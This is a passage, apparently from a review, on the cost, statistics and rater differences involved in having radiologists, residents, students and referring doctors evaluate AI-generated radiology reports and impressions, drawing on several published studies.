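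At $500 an hour, the Moscow design would cost $33,750 for 67.5 hours, or $90,000 for 180 hours. Both totals are estimates based on a US hourly rate and assumed times, not what the Moscow researchers spent.

Other raters are much cheaper. *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023) hired three freelancers on Upwork for a little over $3,700, or roughly $27 to $37 an hour based on the reported rating times. At those rates, the same 67.5 hours would cost about $1,800 to $2,500, so the choice of rater can change the cost more than tenfold.

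In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), seven residents in Berlin rated two models' answers to radiology questions and were not paid for it. An evaluation like this may cost almost no money, but it still takes doctors' time.

### Rating times, fatigue and clinical work

Most published timings are for related tasks, not for radiologists scoring generated reports. The GPT-3 researchers timed the rating of summaries of medical research. *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023) gives timings for labelling medical documents from scratch and for correcting existing labels.

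| Task | Average minutes per item |
|---|---|
| Tracing a cancer patient's treatment through a guideline | 46.5 |
| Labelling a medical document from scratch | 17.6 |
| Rating a summary of one research document | 15–20 |
| Correcting a language model's labels | 11.3 |
| Rating a summary of several research documents | 10–15 |
| Correcting another person's labels | 9.1 |

The cost example in *Metric Match* assumes 5 minutes per rating, which is shorter than any of these. That may be reasonable for a short chest X-ray report, but probably not for a long CT report that the rater has to check against the scan.

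Time per item also excludes the work of organising the ratings. In the cancer study, a second physician also read 11 of the 121 notes, making 132 readings. At 46.5 minutes each, these come to about 102 hours, but Unell and colleagues put the total at more than 130. Meetings to settle disagreements may account for some of the difference. The researchers also had to vet the physicians, verify their certification and monitor their screens to make sure they weren't using AI.

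Radiologists have to fit evaluation around patient care. Each Berlin resident gave 486 ratings on the main question set (27 questions × 2 models × 9 criteria), for a total of 3,402 across all residents. Eminovic and colleagues kept the question set small because each answer needed so many ratings. They also describe growing workloads and common burnout among radiology residents, who often volunteer as raters.

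Fatigue probably lowers the quality of the ratings as well. A tired rater can still notice a clumsy sentence but may miss an omission, because finding one means going back to the scan or the record. Direct measurements of fatigue in raters of generated reports are hard to find. Researchers could test for fatigue by giving each rater the reports in a different random order and comparing early scores with late ones.

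Splitting the work among more raters reduces the load on each, but it makes differences in how strictly they score harder to correct. The Moscow study used 18 radiologists, so an even split would have given each of them 30 summaries.

### What 200 clean reports can show

Suppose radiologists check 200 generated reports and find no harmful errors. The model may still make them. If a share p of all its reports contains a harmful error, the chance that n randomly chosen reports are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to take the highest p for which this chance is still at least 5%:

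(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. If reviewers find no harmful errors in 200 reports, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, a hospital that issued 100,000 such reports a year would have 1,500 with harmful errors.

| Clean reports | Harmful errors could still affect up to about |
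|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three raters spending 5 minutes on each of 3,000 reports would need 750 hours, or $375,000 at $500 an hour.

The calculation assumes that the raters catch every harmful error. If they catch only half, 200 apparently clean reports are consistent with a harmful error rate of up to 3%. More raters per report can catch more of these errors, but they don't increase the number of reports. Six radiologists who each read the same 200 reports produce 1,200 readings, and the upper limit on the error rate is still 1.5% at best.

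The position is worse for uncommon, dangerous conditions. Pneumothorax appeared on 1.8% of the X-rays that the seventeen chest radiologists checked, so 200 similar X-rays would include about four cases. Even if a model reported all four correctly, its true failure rate on pneumothorax could be as high as 53%. (With so few cases, 3/n is too rough and the exact formula is necessary.)

A small test can also miss a serious weakness by chance. In the Berlin study, one model received the lowest rating 11 times, and 10 of those ratings came from a single question. If the test had left out that question, the model would have appeared to have almost no serious failures.

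### Starting again for each model and setting

A radiologist's rating applies only to the text the radiologist read, so it can't be reused for every model the way the answer key to a multiple-choice exam can. When a new model writes different reports for the same scans, the scans and reference reports are still useful, but someone has to rate the new text.

Ratings can be out of date by the time they are published. Eminovic and colleagues collected answers from DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-o1 on 28 March 2025 and published the results on 26 June 2026, almost 15 months later. By September 2025, *CancerGUIDE* was already testing OpenAI's GPT-5. Part of the delay comes from analysis, peer review and publication, so faster rating alone wouldn't remove it.

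A change of setting can also make old ratings a poor guide, even when the model stays the same:

- **Prompt.** One Berlin question asked for a concise answer, which may have cost the model that followed the instruction marks for depth.
- **Scan type.** *RadMatch* (2026), a paper on scoring reports automatically, points out that CT reports of the body are longer than chest X-ray reports and contain more measurements. This gives a model different opportunities for error.
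- **Hospital.** Flamingo-CXR made far more errors on abnormal US scans than on abnormal Indian ones.
- **Language.** The Berlin questions were in German. Eminovic and colleagues warn that the gap between the models may partly reflect how well each handles the language.

Two prompts, three scan types, two hospitals and two languages make 24 combinations. Repeating the 67.5-hour Moscow design for each would take 1,620 hours and cost $810,000 at $500 an hour. Changing one thing at a time from a single starting point would take only six rounds, or 405 hours. But that approach would miss a prompt that works well for chest X-rays and badly for CT, because it never tests the new prompt with the new scan type.

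### The sizes of expert-rated sets

Public sets of reports with radiologists' error counts remain small. For ReXVal, Yu and colleagues used 50 chest X-ray studies with four candidate reports each. Six radiologists each made twelve counts per report, two for each type of error, so the 200 reports required 50 × 4 × 12 × 6 = 14,400 counts.

Later datasets made different compromises. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) describes RadEvalX, in which two radiologists agreed on the errors in 100 reports from one model. *RadEval* (2025) introduced a larger dataset with three generated reports for each of 208 studies. *RadMatch* added chest and abdominal CT.

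| Set | Rated reports | Source of the reports |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200, for 50 studies | Existing reports of other patients |
| RadEvalX | 100, for 100 studies | One report-writing model |
| RadEval's expert set | 624, for 208 studies | Report-writing models |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, from *RadMatch* | 300 | CT reports with deliberately inserted errors |

The largest of these datasets has only about three times as many reports as ReXVal. The number of rated reports also overstates the variety of cases. ReXVal has four reports for each of 50 X-rays, and reports on the same X-ray share a patient and findings, so for some purposes it is closer to a sample of 50 than of 200.

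These sets are mainly used to test automatic metrics, and researchers reuse them because new ratings are so expensive. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) fit its scoring method on ReXVal, and its only outside test was the 100 reports of RadEvalX. *RadRef* (2026) also used ReXVal, but described the set as small and noted that its texts don't come from current report generators. It added 500 more studies with reports from two public models.

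Software can produce much larger sets by inserting errors into real reports. The test portion of ReXErr, for example, contains 19,859 sentences. But inserting an error doesn't show how serious a radiologist would judge it to be, so *RadOT-Eval* used ReXErr only to check whether its method scored damaged reports as riskier than clean ones.

The CT ratings in *RadMatch* suggest that this caution is justified. Every inserted error was meant to be clinically significant, yet the radiologists rated as significant only 29% of the 1,582 errors they recorded. They also disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which errors existed. Counting harmful errors therefore probably requires more raters per report than counting all errors, in addition to the many reports needed to find rare ones.

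### When a small panel is enough

This expense is arguably unnecessary when one model is clearly better. The Berlin residents rated DeepSeek-R1 4.51 out of 5 on average and ChatGPT-o1 3.73. Seven raters and 27 questions were enough to establish that difference well beyond chance, and another hundred raters would have been unlikely to change the ranking.

A standard approximation shows why. When the same panel scores both models on the same cases, the number of cases needed is about

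n ≈ 8 × (s / d)²

where d is the true average difference between the models and s is the standard deviation of the difference from case to case. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If s is 1 point, a difference of 0.8 points needs about 13 cases, 0.4 needs 50, 0.2 needs 200 and 0.1 needs 800. Each time the difference halves, the number of cases quadruples. A small panel can therefore reject a weak model cheaply, but choosing between two good ones may take hundreds of cases.

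The argument also holds only for average quality. Suppose one model makes a harmful error in 1% of reports and another in 2%. Their average scores on a five-point scale could be almost identical, and reliably detecting the difference in error rates takes about 2,300 reports from each model, even with perfect raters.

A large difference in scores doesn't always mean a large difference in quality, either. DeepSeek-R1's answers were longer, and Eminovic and colleagues acknowledge that the residents may have mistaken length for educational value. Adding raters with the same preference wouldn't correct for this, so the money would be better spent on a second comparison with answers of similar length.

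## What students, residents and attending radiologists notice in a report

If the Berlin residents did favour the longer answers, their inexperience is one possible explanation. People often expect beginners to judge a report mainly by its language and structure, residents by its findings and terminology, and experienced radiologists by what it would mean for the patient.

In the invented pneumonia report, a medical student would object to the thirty-word sentence about the heart. A resident would notice the missing effusion. An attending would also consider what the effusion could lead to and mark the report down more heavily for omitting it. If raters do differ in this way, a panel of students, however large, will pass a fluent report with a dangerous omission.

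Several studies have had people at different levels of training judge the same texts, but few of those texts were generated radiology reports. The studies also had only one to nine people at each level.

### Why training might change what a rater notices

*Expertise in clinical pathology* describes a model of medical expertise by Boshuizen and Schmidt. Medical students first learn detailed biomedical concepts and reason from one to the next in small steps. With practice on real patients, they start to link a symptom directly to a diagnosis. Experienced doctors rely on "illness scripts", which combine the conditions that lead to a disease, the fault in the body and its consequences.

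A student may have to work out why fluid collects beside an infected lung. An attending probably has a mental script for pneumonia with an effusion that includes the possible need for a drain. This would explain why experienced raters recognize the clinical consequence sooner.

Nothing in the model suggests that beginners focus on the wording instead. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes a finding that students recalled more of a case than experts did, because they had to process it in detail. A student might therefore notice more small omissions in a report than an attending does. But those students were trying to diagnose a case, so the finding may not apply to grading someone else's report.

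### Attendings and residents on the same breast reports

The closest thing to a direct test is *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o compared residents' draft reports with the attendings' final versions and explained what the residents had got wrong. To check this feedback, four attendings and four residents each judged the same 100 pairs of reports. The attendings had all completed breast imaging fellowships 2 to 15 years earlier. Three residents were in their first year and one was in the second.

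The reports used BI-RADS, a standard system for breast imaging with its own vocabulary and a set of numbered categories, each tied to a next step. Category 2 means benign, for example, while category 3 means probably benign and usually leads to another scan within six months. For each pair, the readers answered yes or no to three questions:

- Findings: did the resident omit a significant finding, or add one that the attending didn't report?
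- Descriptions: did the resident misuse or leave out standard BI-RADS terms?
- Diagnoses: did the resident choose a BI-RADS category that didn't fit their own description?

The questions match the expectation fairly well. Descriptions are about terminology, and a wrong category can send a patient for an unnecessary scan or delay a necessary one. If attention shifts with training, residents should do about as well as attendings on descriptions and fall behind on diagnoses. Verdone and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets here:

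| Error type | Four attendings | Four residents |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 0.81 (0.72–0.90) | 0.72 (0.61–0.82) |
| Descriptions | 0.65 (0.53–0.75) | 0.59 (0.47–0.69) |
| Diagnoses | 0.65 (0.45–0.79) | 0.52 (0.32–0.66) |

The attendings agreed with one another more than the residents did on all three questions, and the gap was widest for diagnoses, as expected. But the intervals overlap in every row. They also probably account only for the uncertainty from sampling reports, not from sampling readers. With four people in each group, one resident with unusual ratings could produce the whole gap.

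Verdone and colleagues then replaced each reader in turn with GPT-4o and recalculated alpha. Replacing an attending lowered the attendings' agreement by 0.03 to 0.08 on average, while replacing a resident raised the residents' by 0.01 to 0.04. None of these changes was statistically significant, but they are compatible with the idea that the attendings shared a standard that neither the residents nor the model had fully learned.

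The readers' comments are more direct evidence of what raters notice than agreement is. After giving their own answers, the readers saw GPT-4o's answers, rated each piece of feedback as helpful or not, and could add a comment.

| Comments on | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 47 (28%) | 42 (29%) |
| Descriptions | 73 (44%) | 65 (45%) |
| Diagnoses | 45 (27%) | 39 (27%) |
| Total | 165 | 146 |

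These proportions hardly differ between residents and attendings, which counts against a strong shift of attention from terms to consequences. However, the comments reflect GPT-4o's mistakes at least as much as the readers' interests, because the form had a separate comment box for each error type and readers wrote 266 of the 311 comments after rating the feedback unhelpful.

The screen also showed the attending's additions in green and deletions in red, so readers didn't have to find the differences between the two reports themselves. Any advantage attendings have in spotting a missing finding unaided would barely show up in this design. Residents had written the drafts, so the study can't show how either group would react to a language model's fluent but faulty text.

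Terminology caused problems at both levels. Verdone and colleagues traced most disagreements over descriptions to whether a change of wording mattered clinically or was only stylistic. Experienced radiologists evidently still care about wording. Among the 18 teaching attendings in breast imaging in their department, some give the size and position of every cyst, while others write "benign cysts in both breasts".

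Residents found the feedback helpful slightly more often than attendings did (89.75% vs. 87.75% for findings, 83% vs. 81.5% for descriptions, and 92% vs. 87% for diagnoses). Verdone and colleagues suggest that explanations are especially useful to less experienced readers. But residents may also be worse at telling when an explanation is wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study in which expertise made readers less likely to accept incorrect suggestions.

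It isn't always clear who is wrong. In one case, a resident had described a complicated cyst and chosen category 2, benign. GPT-4o marked this as wrong because the cyst pointed to category 3. An attending sided with the resident, commenting that a complicated cyst is benign. But the instructions Verdone and colleagues gave GPT-4o list an isolated complicated cyst under category 3, so the attending was overriding the written criteria that the model had followed. A resident who had learned the criteria from a similar list might well have found the feedback helpful.

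### Junior and senior residents

The seven Berlin residents ranged from the second to the fifth year of training. Eminovic and colleagues compared the four in their second year with the three more senior ones. Across both models and all nine criteria, the juniors gave an average of 4.15 and the seniors 4.08, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any criterion. The juniors rated ChatGPT-o1, the weaker of the two models, higher than the seniors did, with an average of 3.81 against 3.63.

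That last difference is weak evidence about junior and senior residents in general, even though its p-value is 0.02. The researchers used a rank test, and there are only 35 ways to divide seven people into a group of four and a group of three, so a two-sided test on the seven residents could not give a p-value below 2/35, or 0.057. The test must therefore have treated many average scores as separate observations. The result suggests that these four juniors were more generous than these three seniors across the set of questions, but one lenient junior or one strict senior could be enough to cause that.

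The scores on individual criteria don't fit the expectation well either. For ChatGPT-o1, only structure had a significant gap, with juniors scoring it 4.00 and seniors 3.57. The juniors found less wrong with structure than the seniors did, even though structure is supposed to be what beginners notice. On correctness, where greater knowledge should matter most, the gap across both models was only 0.09 points.

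Every resident had a reference answer that two experienced radiologists had reviewed, which may have made up for some of what the junior residents didn't know. An evaluation without reference answers could easily find a larger difference. Eminovic and colleagues also warn that residents at any level may have overlooked subtle errors that an attending would catch.

Residents agreed less about language than about facts. The ICC for a single resident was 0.22 for comprehensibility and 0.61 for factual accuracy. The reference answers probably helped residents agree on the facts, and most comprehensibility scores were high, which tends to lower the ICC because the scores vary little. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that language is easy to judge or that any rater can do it.

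Chapellier, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Generated Differential Diagnoses in Radiology Education*, found a much larger difference between training levels, but they studied teaching texts instead of reports. Four junior trainees (years 1 and 2) and nine advanced trainees (years 3 to 5) from centres in Switzerland, Italy and Belgium read about up to 225 topics, such as a cavity in the lung. For each topic, they read a standard casebook's explanation of the possible diagnoses and then one by ChatGPT-4o. They ranked the casebook, ChatGPT's text and their own clinical experience by usefulness.

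The juniors ranked ChatGPT's text first in 66.6% of cases and the advanced trainees in 22.1%. Part of this gap arises because the advanced trainees had more experience, which they ranked first in 35% of cases, while the juniors ranked theirs first in less than 1%. Among the remaining cases, the juniors still ranked ChatGPT's text first about two-thirds of the time, and the advanced trainees about one-third.

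This comparison used each person's average as a single observation, unlike the Berlin one. In the 36 possible pairings of a junior with an advanced trainee, the junior ranked ChatGPT's text higher than the trainee did in the equivalent of 32. The exact percentages are less certain because one table in the paper lists 900 evaluations by juniors and another lists 775.

When the same trainees scored ChatGPT's text from 1 to 5, their scores barely differed by level of training, although their rankings had differed greatly. Juniors gave it 4.5 for clarity and advanced trainees gave it 4.3. For usefulness in understanding the final diagnosis, the scores were 4.1 and 4.2. Scores for trust and for usefulness for the list of possible diagnoses did not differ significantly. Whether a study finds an effect of training can therefore depend on whether it uses scores or rankings.

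Chapellier and colleagues suggest that the four juniors may have preferred ChatGPT because its bulleted summaries were easier for beginners to absorb, because the juniors were keener on the technology, or because they failed to see what was missing. Participants did remark that ChatGPT sometimes left out diagnoses that the casebook included. Only the third explanation would support the idea that juniors notice different faults, and the rankings can't distinguish it from the other two.

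### Two residents in Milan

Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, did use generated radiology reports. They collected 125 reports in Italian on MRI scans of the lower back. Five radiologists had written 104 of them in routine care, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other 21 from clinical details and findings that the researchers supplied. A board-certified radiologist with two years' experience and two senior residents scored every report from 1 to 5 on six criteria. They also guessed whether a radiologist or an AI had written it. (A general practitioner and an orthopaedic surgeon took part too, but scored only intelligibility.)

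The table gives each rater's median scores, first for the generated reports and then for the radiologists' reports.

| | Radiologist | Resident 1 | Resident 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical information | 2 / 4 | 2 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
| Imaging technique | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Findings | 2 / 3 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 |
| Impression | 2 / 4 | 2 / 5 | 4 / 5 |
| Intelligibility for radiologists | 2 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
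| Adherence to guidelines | 2 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
| Generated reports identified as AI | 14 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Radiologists' reports mistaken for AI | 8 of 104 | 25 of 104 | 0 of 104 |

All three raters preferred the radiologists' reports to the LLM-generated ones on everything except the description of the imaging technique, which they scored low in both. The qualified radiologist was stricter than the residents, especially with other radiologists' reports. Training might explain this difference, but one radiologist's ratings can't establish that, and this radiologist had only two years' experience. Zanardo and colleagues note that the panel had no senior radiologist.

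In this task, training level was a poor guide to what a particular person would notice. The two residents were at the same stage of training, but Resident 2 identified 14 of the 21 generated reports and never mistook a radiologist's report for an AI's. Resident 1 identified 3 and wrongly attributed 25 of the radiologists' reports to the AI, which is no better than guessing. Resident 2's results were much closer to the radiologist's than to Resident 1's.

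The residents also disagreed on the generated impressions. Resident 1 gave them a median of 2 and Resident 2 a median of 4. Residents would have seemed as critical of them as the radiologist was if only Resident 1 had taken part, and far more lenient if only Resident 2 had.

Resident 1's scores show that recognising an AI's writing and judging its quality are separate skills. This resident mistook 18 of the 21 generated reports for a radiologist's work but gave them a median of 2 for findings, compared with 5 for the real radiologists' reports. Zanardo and colleagues suggest that Resident 1 may have had less exposure to structured reporting or a lower threshold for accepting content. Limited exposure could explain why the resident didn't recognise the generated reports, but a low threshold doesn't fit the low scores.

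No rater saw the scans, so the scores for findings and impressions reflect how complete and coherent the text seemed. ChatGPT's reports also described invented scenarios, while the radiologists' reports described real patients, so the gap in scores may partly reflect what the researchers gave ChatGPT. These problems affect the comparison between ChatGPT and the radiologists more than the comparison between the two residents, who read the same 125 texts.

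Raters also differ by specialty, as well as by level of training. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), radiologists marked down a general-purpose model's impressions, while oncologists had no significant preference.

### Drawing the right conclusion from a report

Preferences and scores have no right answer, so it is hard to tell whether an experienced rater notices more or just has different tastes. Studies of report labelling avoid this problem by comparing each reader's labels with an expert standard.

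Before the current language models, Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors other than neuroradiologists could label reports on brain MRI scans. In *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports*, they needed thousands of labelled reports to train a classifier, a program that sorts reports into normal and abnormal, and neuroradiologists are scarce. They gave six months of training each to a hospital doctor with ten years' experience in stroke and neurology and a third-year radiology trainee.

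The neurologist only had to label each report as describing a normal or an abnormal brain. These labels matched the neuroradiologists' 92.7% of the time, but the neurologist recognised only 77.2% of the abnormal reports. The trainee had the harder job of marking 12 kinds of abnormality, such as a tumour or a recent stroke, and on average recognised 64.4% of those present. Both rarely marked an abnormality that the neuroradiologists had not, with specificities above 98%, so they mostly erred by missing abnormalities that the reports described.

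Wood and colleagues then measured how the neurologist's mistakes affected a classifier trained on the neurologist's labels. They compared it with one trained on a neuroradiologist's labels, setting both to catch 90% of abnormal reports. The neurologist-trained classifier wrongly flagged 10.5% of normal reports, compared with 2.3% for the other. Its F1 score, which balances missed abnormalities against false alarms and has a maximum of 100%, was 75.8%, compared with 90.3%.

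The neurologist also labelled the 12 kinds of abnormality, and the average kappa with the trainee's labels was 0.64. Other researchers had accepted labels with less agreement. But the trainee was missing over a third of the abnormalities at the time, so two raters below specialist level can agree fairly well while missing the same ones.

The neuroradiologists had an advantage in this comparison because their team had written the labelling rules. Writing them took four neuroradiologists more than six months and a preliminary look at over 1,000 reports. Some of the other doctors' "errors" may have been reasonable readings that differed from those rules. The neurologist's and the trainee's results come from different tasks, so they don't show which of them labelled better.

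Two more recent studies had readers at three levels of expertise work from report text. In *Evaluation of large language models for PI-RADS score extraction*, readers rated the suspicion of prostate cancer using only the written MRI report. The study measured how well each reader's scores separated patients with significant cancer from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The expert reached 0.89, the fellow 0.86 and the resident 0.81.

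In the other study, *Etiologic classification of suspected MINOCA using cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports*, readers used heart MRI reports to decide why patients seemed to have had a heart attack although their coronary arteries were not blocked. The intermediate and junior readers picked the correct cause about equally often. But the ICC with the reference diagnosis was 0.82 for the expert and intermediate readers and only 0.52 for the junior, which the researchers attribute to the junior's wrong answers being further from the correct category. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because an ICC depends on distances between categories, and causes of heart disease have no obvious order.

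These results fit the expectation about experienced radiologists, who seem better at working out what a report implies. But the prostate and heart studies had only one reader at each level, and the two Milan residents differed widely despite being at the same level. None of these studies asked readers to judge language, so they can't show whether beginners favour it.

### Where novices and experienced readers look

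If beginners concentrate on wording, they might spend more time looking at the text of a report. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of eight people as they reported chest X-rays. Four were novices, two medical students and two residents early in their training, who had reported an average of 75 chest X-rays before the study. The other four were residents further into their training, who had reported more than 4,500 on average, so the study included no attendings.

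Each reader reported the same 35 X-rays three times, at least two weeks apart, with the X-ray on one half of the screen and the report on the other. The first time, they typed the report in their own words. The second time, they filled in a template, and the third time, they corrected a template that an AI model had already filled in.

| | Novices | More experienced residents |
|---|---|---|
| Own words: seconds looking at the X-ray | 28.4 | 8.1 |
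| Own words: seconds looking at the report | 13.6 | 9.2 |
| Own words: agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| AI-completed template: seconds looking at the X-ray | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| AI-completed template: seconds looking at the report | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| AI-completed template: agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the novices wrote in their own words, they looked at both halves of the screen for longer, but most of the extra time went to the X-ray. They spent about two-thirds of their looking time on it, compared with just under half for the experienced residents. The novices probably needed longer to find and interpret what the others saw quickly. Even with the extra time, they agreed less with the panel of expert radiologists.

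The AI-completed template removed the difference in accuracy between the two groups and most of the difference in looking time. A rater who checks a generated report also starts with a draft. With a draft, the novices spent less than a third as much time looking at the X-ray. They were right to rely on it here, since the AI alone reached a kappa of 0.81 and did better than either group. With a worse model, relying on the draft in the same way would lead them to miss errors.

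Some of the change may come from practice, since everyone completed the three versions in the same order with the same X-rays. The template was also quicker to fill in, regardless of who completed it. The readers were producing reports rather than rating them, so their eye movements are only limited evidence of how they would divide their attention as raters.

### Medical students as raters

The boldest part of the expectation concerns medical students, but studies in which they rate generated radiology reports are very hard to find. The students in the gaze study read X-rays. In *AI in Dental Radiology*, students wrote reports, and the researchers compared those reports with ChatGPT's versions using readability formulas and counts of words and mistakes. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a systematic review, covers evaluations by patients, the public and clinicians,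 and medical students don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

The results for junior residents don't show what students notice, because even first-year residents learn what attendings care about when attendings correct their drafts. The two students in the gaze study don't represent students in general either. At their hospital in Aachen, final-year students on a four-month radiology rotation report X-rays under supervision, much as first-year residents do. A second-year student who has never seen a radiology report may behave quite differently.

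The difference between residents and attendings may also not extend to students. *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum* compared people from premedical students to residents and found that reasoning did not improve steadily with training. First-year medical students gave sparser accounts of their thinking than premedical students, third-year medical students or residents. The paper attributes this "apprentice effect" to anxiety and embarrassment. A student who is afraid of being wrong might notice both a missing finding and an awkward sentence but mention only the sentence.

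A direct and fairly simple test would be to have students, residents and attendings score the same generated reports, some correct but wordy and others fluent but missing an important finding. If the expectation is right, students will mark down the wordy reports and pass the fluent ones, and attendings will do the opposite. Each group would need enough people to show whether the levels differ by more than the two residents in Milan differed from each other.

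## How subspecialists and referring doctors judge the same text

Doctors with equally long training can judge a report differently because they use it for different things. An oncologist deciding whether chemotherapy is working needs a lymph node's current size and its size three months ago, while an emergency doctor looking for internal bleeding doesn't need either measurement. Each learns from daily work which details change the next decision and starts to see the rest as unnecessary.

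Raters therefore differ in the kind of expertise they have as well as the amount. The studies that compare them by role are about as small as those that compare raters by years of training, and several have only two to four people in a role.

### What doctors do with a report

*How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (Kassab, Bailly et al., 2026) surveyed 1,253 doctors in France about how they read and use CT and MRI reports. The last column of the table covers all 1,064 respondents outside surgery, including the emergency doctors, oncologists and general practitioners.

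| Doctors | Habit | This group | All non-surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 surgeons | Look only at the images | 33.9% | 5.6% |
| 99 emergency doctors | Copy the radiologist's conclusion into the record unchanged | 88.9% | 59.5% |
| 70 oncologists | Reword or shorten the conclusion | 58.0% | 38.4% |
| 306 general practitioners | Read the conclusion, then the findings if it seems necessary | 46.7% | 34.1% |

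(One passage in the paper gives 28.0% for the surgeons, but the published counts, 64 of 189, support 33.9%.)

Surgeons were also nearly twice as likely as other doctors to think that treatment advice is outside the radiologist's role (27.5% vs. 14.4%). Referring doctors could therefore disagree about whether ending a generated report with such advice should raise or lower its score.

These habits suggest that doctors who put the impression straight into the record might reward one that is short and makes sense on its own, while those who rewrite it might tolerate more detail. But Kassab and colleagues asked about habits, not generated text. Only 7.4% of the doctors they contacted replied, and 71% of respondents were under 35.

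### Three impressions for each of 200 cancer scans

The cancer-centre study by Phadke and colleagues put the same generated text in front of radiologists and oncologists. They took 200 CT reports from the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, 50 from each of four abdominal radiologists, and compared three versions of the impression:

- **Original:** the radiologist's own, averaging 41 words.
- **Custom model:** a commercial product from the company Rad AI, which had trained it on two to five years of the same four radiologists' reports. Its impressions averaged 34 words.
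- **Generic model:** OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with detailed instructions but no sample reports. Its impressions averaged 75 words and listed about six separate points, compared with three in the other versions.

Both models worked from the findings, the reason for the scan and the imaging technique.

Ten board-certified doctors rated the impressions. The four original authors each judged their own 50 cases. Three other abdominal radiologists and three oncologists each judged 80 cases chosen at random, and 40 cases in each of these two groups went to two raters. The raters were not told where an impression came from, but they must often have identified the generic ones by their length. The original authors may also have recognised their own phrasing, even after at least six months.

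For each case, the rater picked one preferred impression. Phadke and colleagues published the differences between the versions' shares, from which it is possible to work back to the counts:

| Preferred version | Four original authors | Three independent radiologists | Three oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 105 (53%) | 102 (43%) | 73 (30%) |
| Custom model | 87 (44%) | 105 (44%) | 86 (36%) |
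| Generic model | 8 (4%) | 33 (14%) | 81 (34%) |
| Cases judged | 200 | 240 | 240 |

Both groups of radiologists clearly preferred the short impressions to the generic model's long ones. The oncologists split their choices almost evenly, with no statistically significant differences between versions.

The radiologists rejected the generic model even though they found its impressions accurate and complete. On a three-point scale, the independent radiologists gave its impressions 2.88 for correctness, slightly above the original impressions (2.80) and the custom model's (2.85), and rated them the most complete. But the generic impressions scored 1.36 for conciseness, compared with 2.72 and 2.80 for the other two versions. The oncologists found the generic impressions a little clearer than the others (2.92 against 2.79 and 2.76) but no more useful.

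Radiologists scored completeness, correctness and conciseness, while oncologists scored clarity and clinical utility. Because nobody asked the oncologists about conciseness, their scores can't show whether they didn't mind the length or disliked it but valued the extra explanation more. The only questions both professions answered were which version they preferred and how likely and how serious any harm to the patient would be. All three groups rated the potential for harm as very low.

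An oncologist who follows a patient through months of treatment may well find all six points useful, while a radiologist may see the same list as a failure to identify the most important one. But the oncologists were not quite in the position of real referring doctors, because they received a random sample of cases and so had probably never met most of the patients or ordered their scans.

Several authors work or have worked for Rad AI, which makes the custom model. The company also funded the study, and its employees took part in the statistical analysis. These ties matter most for the finding that the custom model nearly matched the radiologists, because that result favours the company. The comparison was also uneven, because the custom model had learned the radiologists' style from years of their reports, while the generic model had not been trained on any of them. The contrast between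 radiologists and oncologists has less obvious commercial value, but it rests on three people in one profession and seven in the other.

### Agreement within each profession

The 40 cases with two raters in each group allowed Phadke and colleagues to measure agreement among the independent radiologists and among the oncologists. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.09 to 0.67:

| | Independent radiologists | Oncologists |
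|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.67 | – |
| Completeness | 0.30 | – |
| Correctness | 0.03 | – |
| Clarity | – | 0.05 |
| Clinical utility | – | −0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Extent of harm | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Preferred impression | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The oncologists split evenly overall, but they seem to have preferred the long version for some patients and a short one for others. Their alpha of 0.29 (bottom row) implies that two oncologists reading the same case picked the same version about half the time, compared with about a third if they had been indifferent. The radiologists mostly avoided the generic model, but their choice between the two short versions was close to random. Both alphas are imprecise because there were only 40 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the oncologists runs from 0.05 to 0.50.

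Phadke and colleagues argue that the low agreement on most qualities probably reflects legitimate differences in judgement and communication style rather than measurement error, but their data can't show which explanation is right. The average scores for every quality except conciseness were between 2.66 and 2.95 out of 3, so alpha may be low for the same reason as with the simplified shoulder reports. Conciseness had the highest alpha and was the only quality on which the versions differed greatly.

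The raters also received no training on the scales, because Phadke and colleagues wanted each doctor's natural view. As a result, two oncologists who disagreed about "clinical utility" may have had different patients in mind, applied different standards or defined the term differently.

### Referring doctors and radiologists in two other studies

An earlier study, *Evaluating GPT-4 on Impressions Generation in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Ong and colleagues, 2023), found a sharper conflict. The researchers gave GPT-4 the findings from 50 chest X-ray reports and asked for a one-line impression of each. Three radiologists and two referring doctors scored these and the radiologist-written impressions from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

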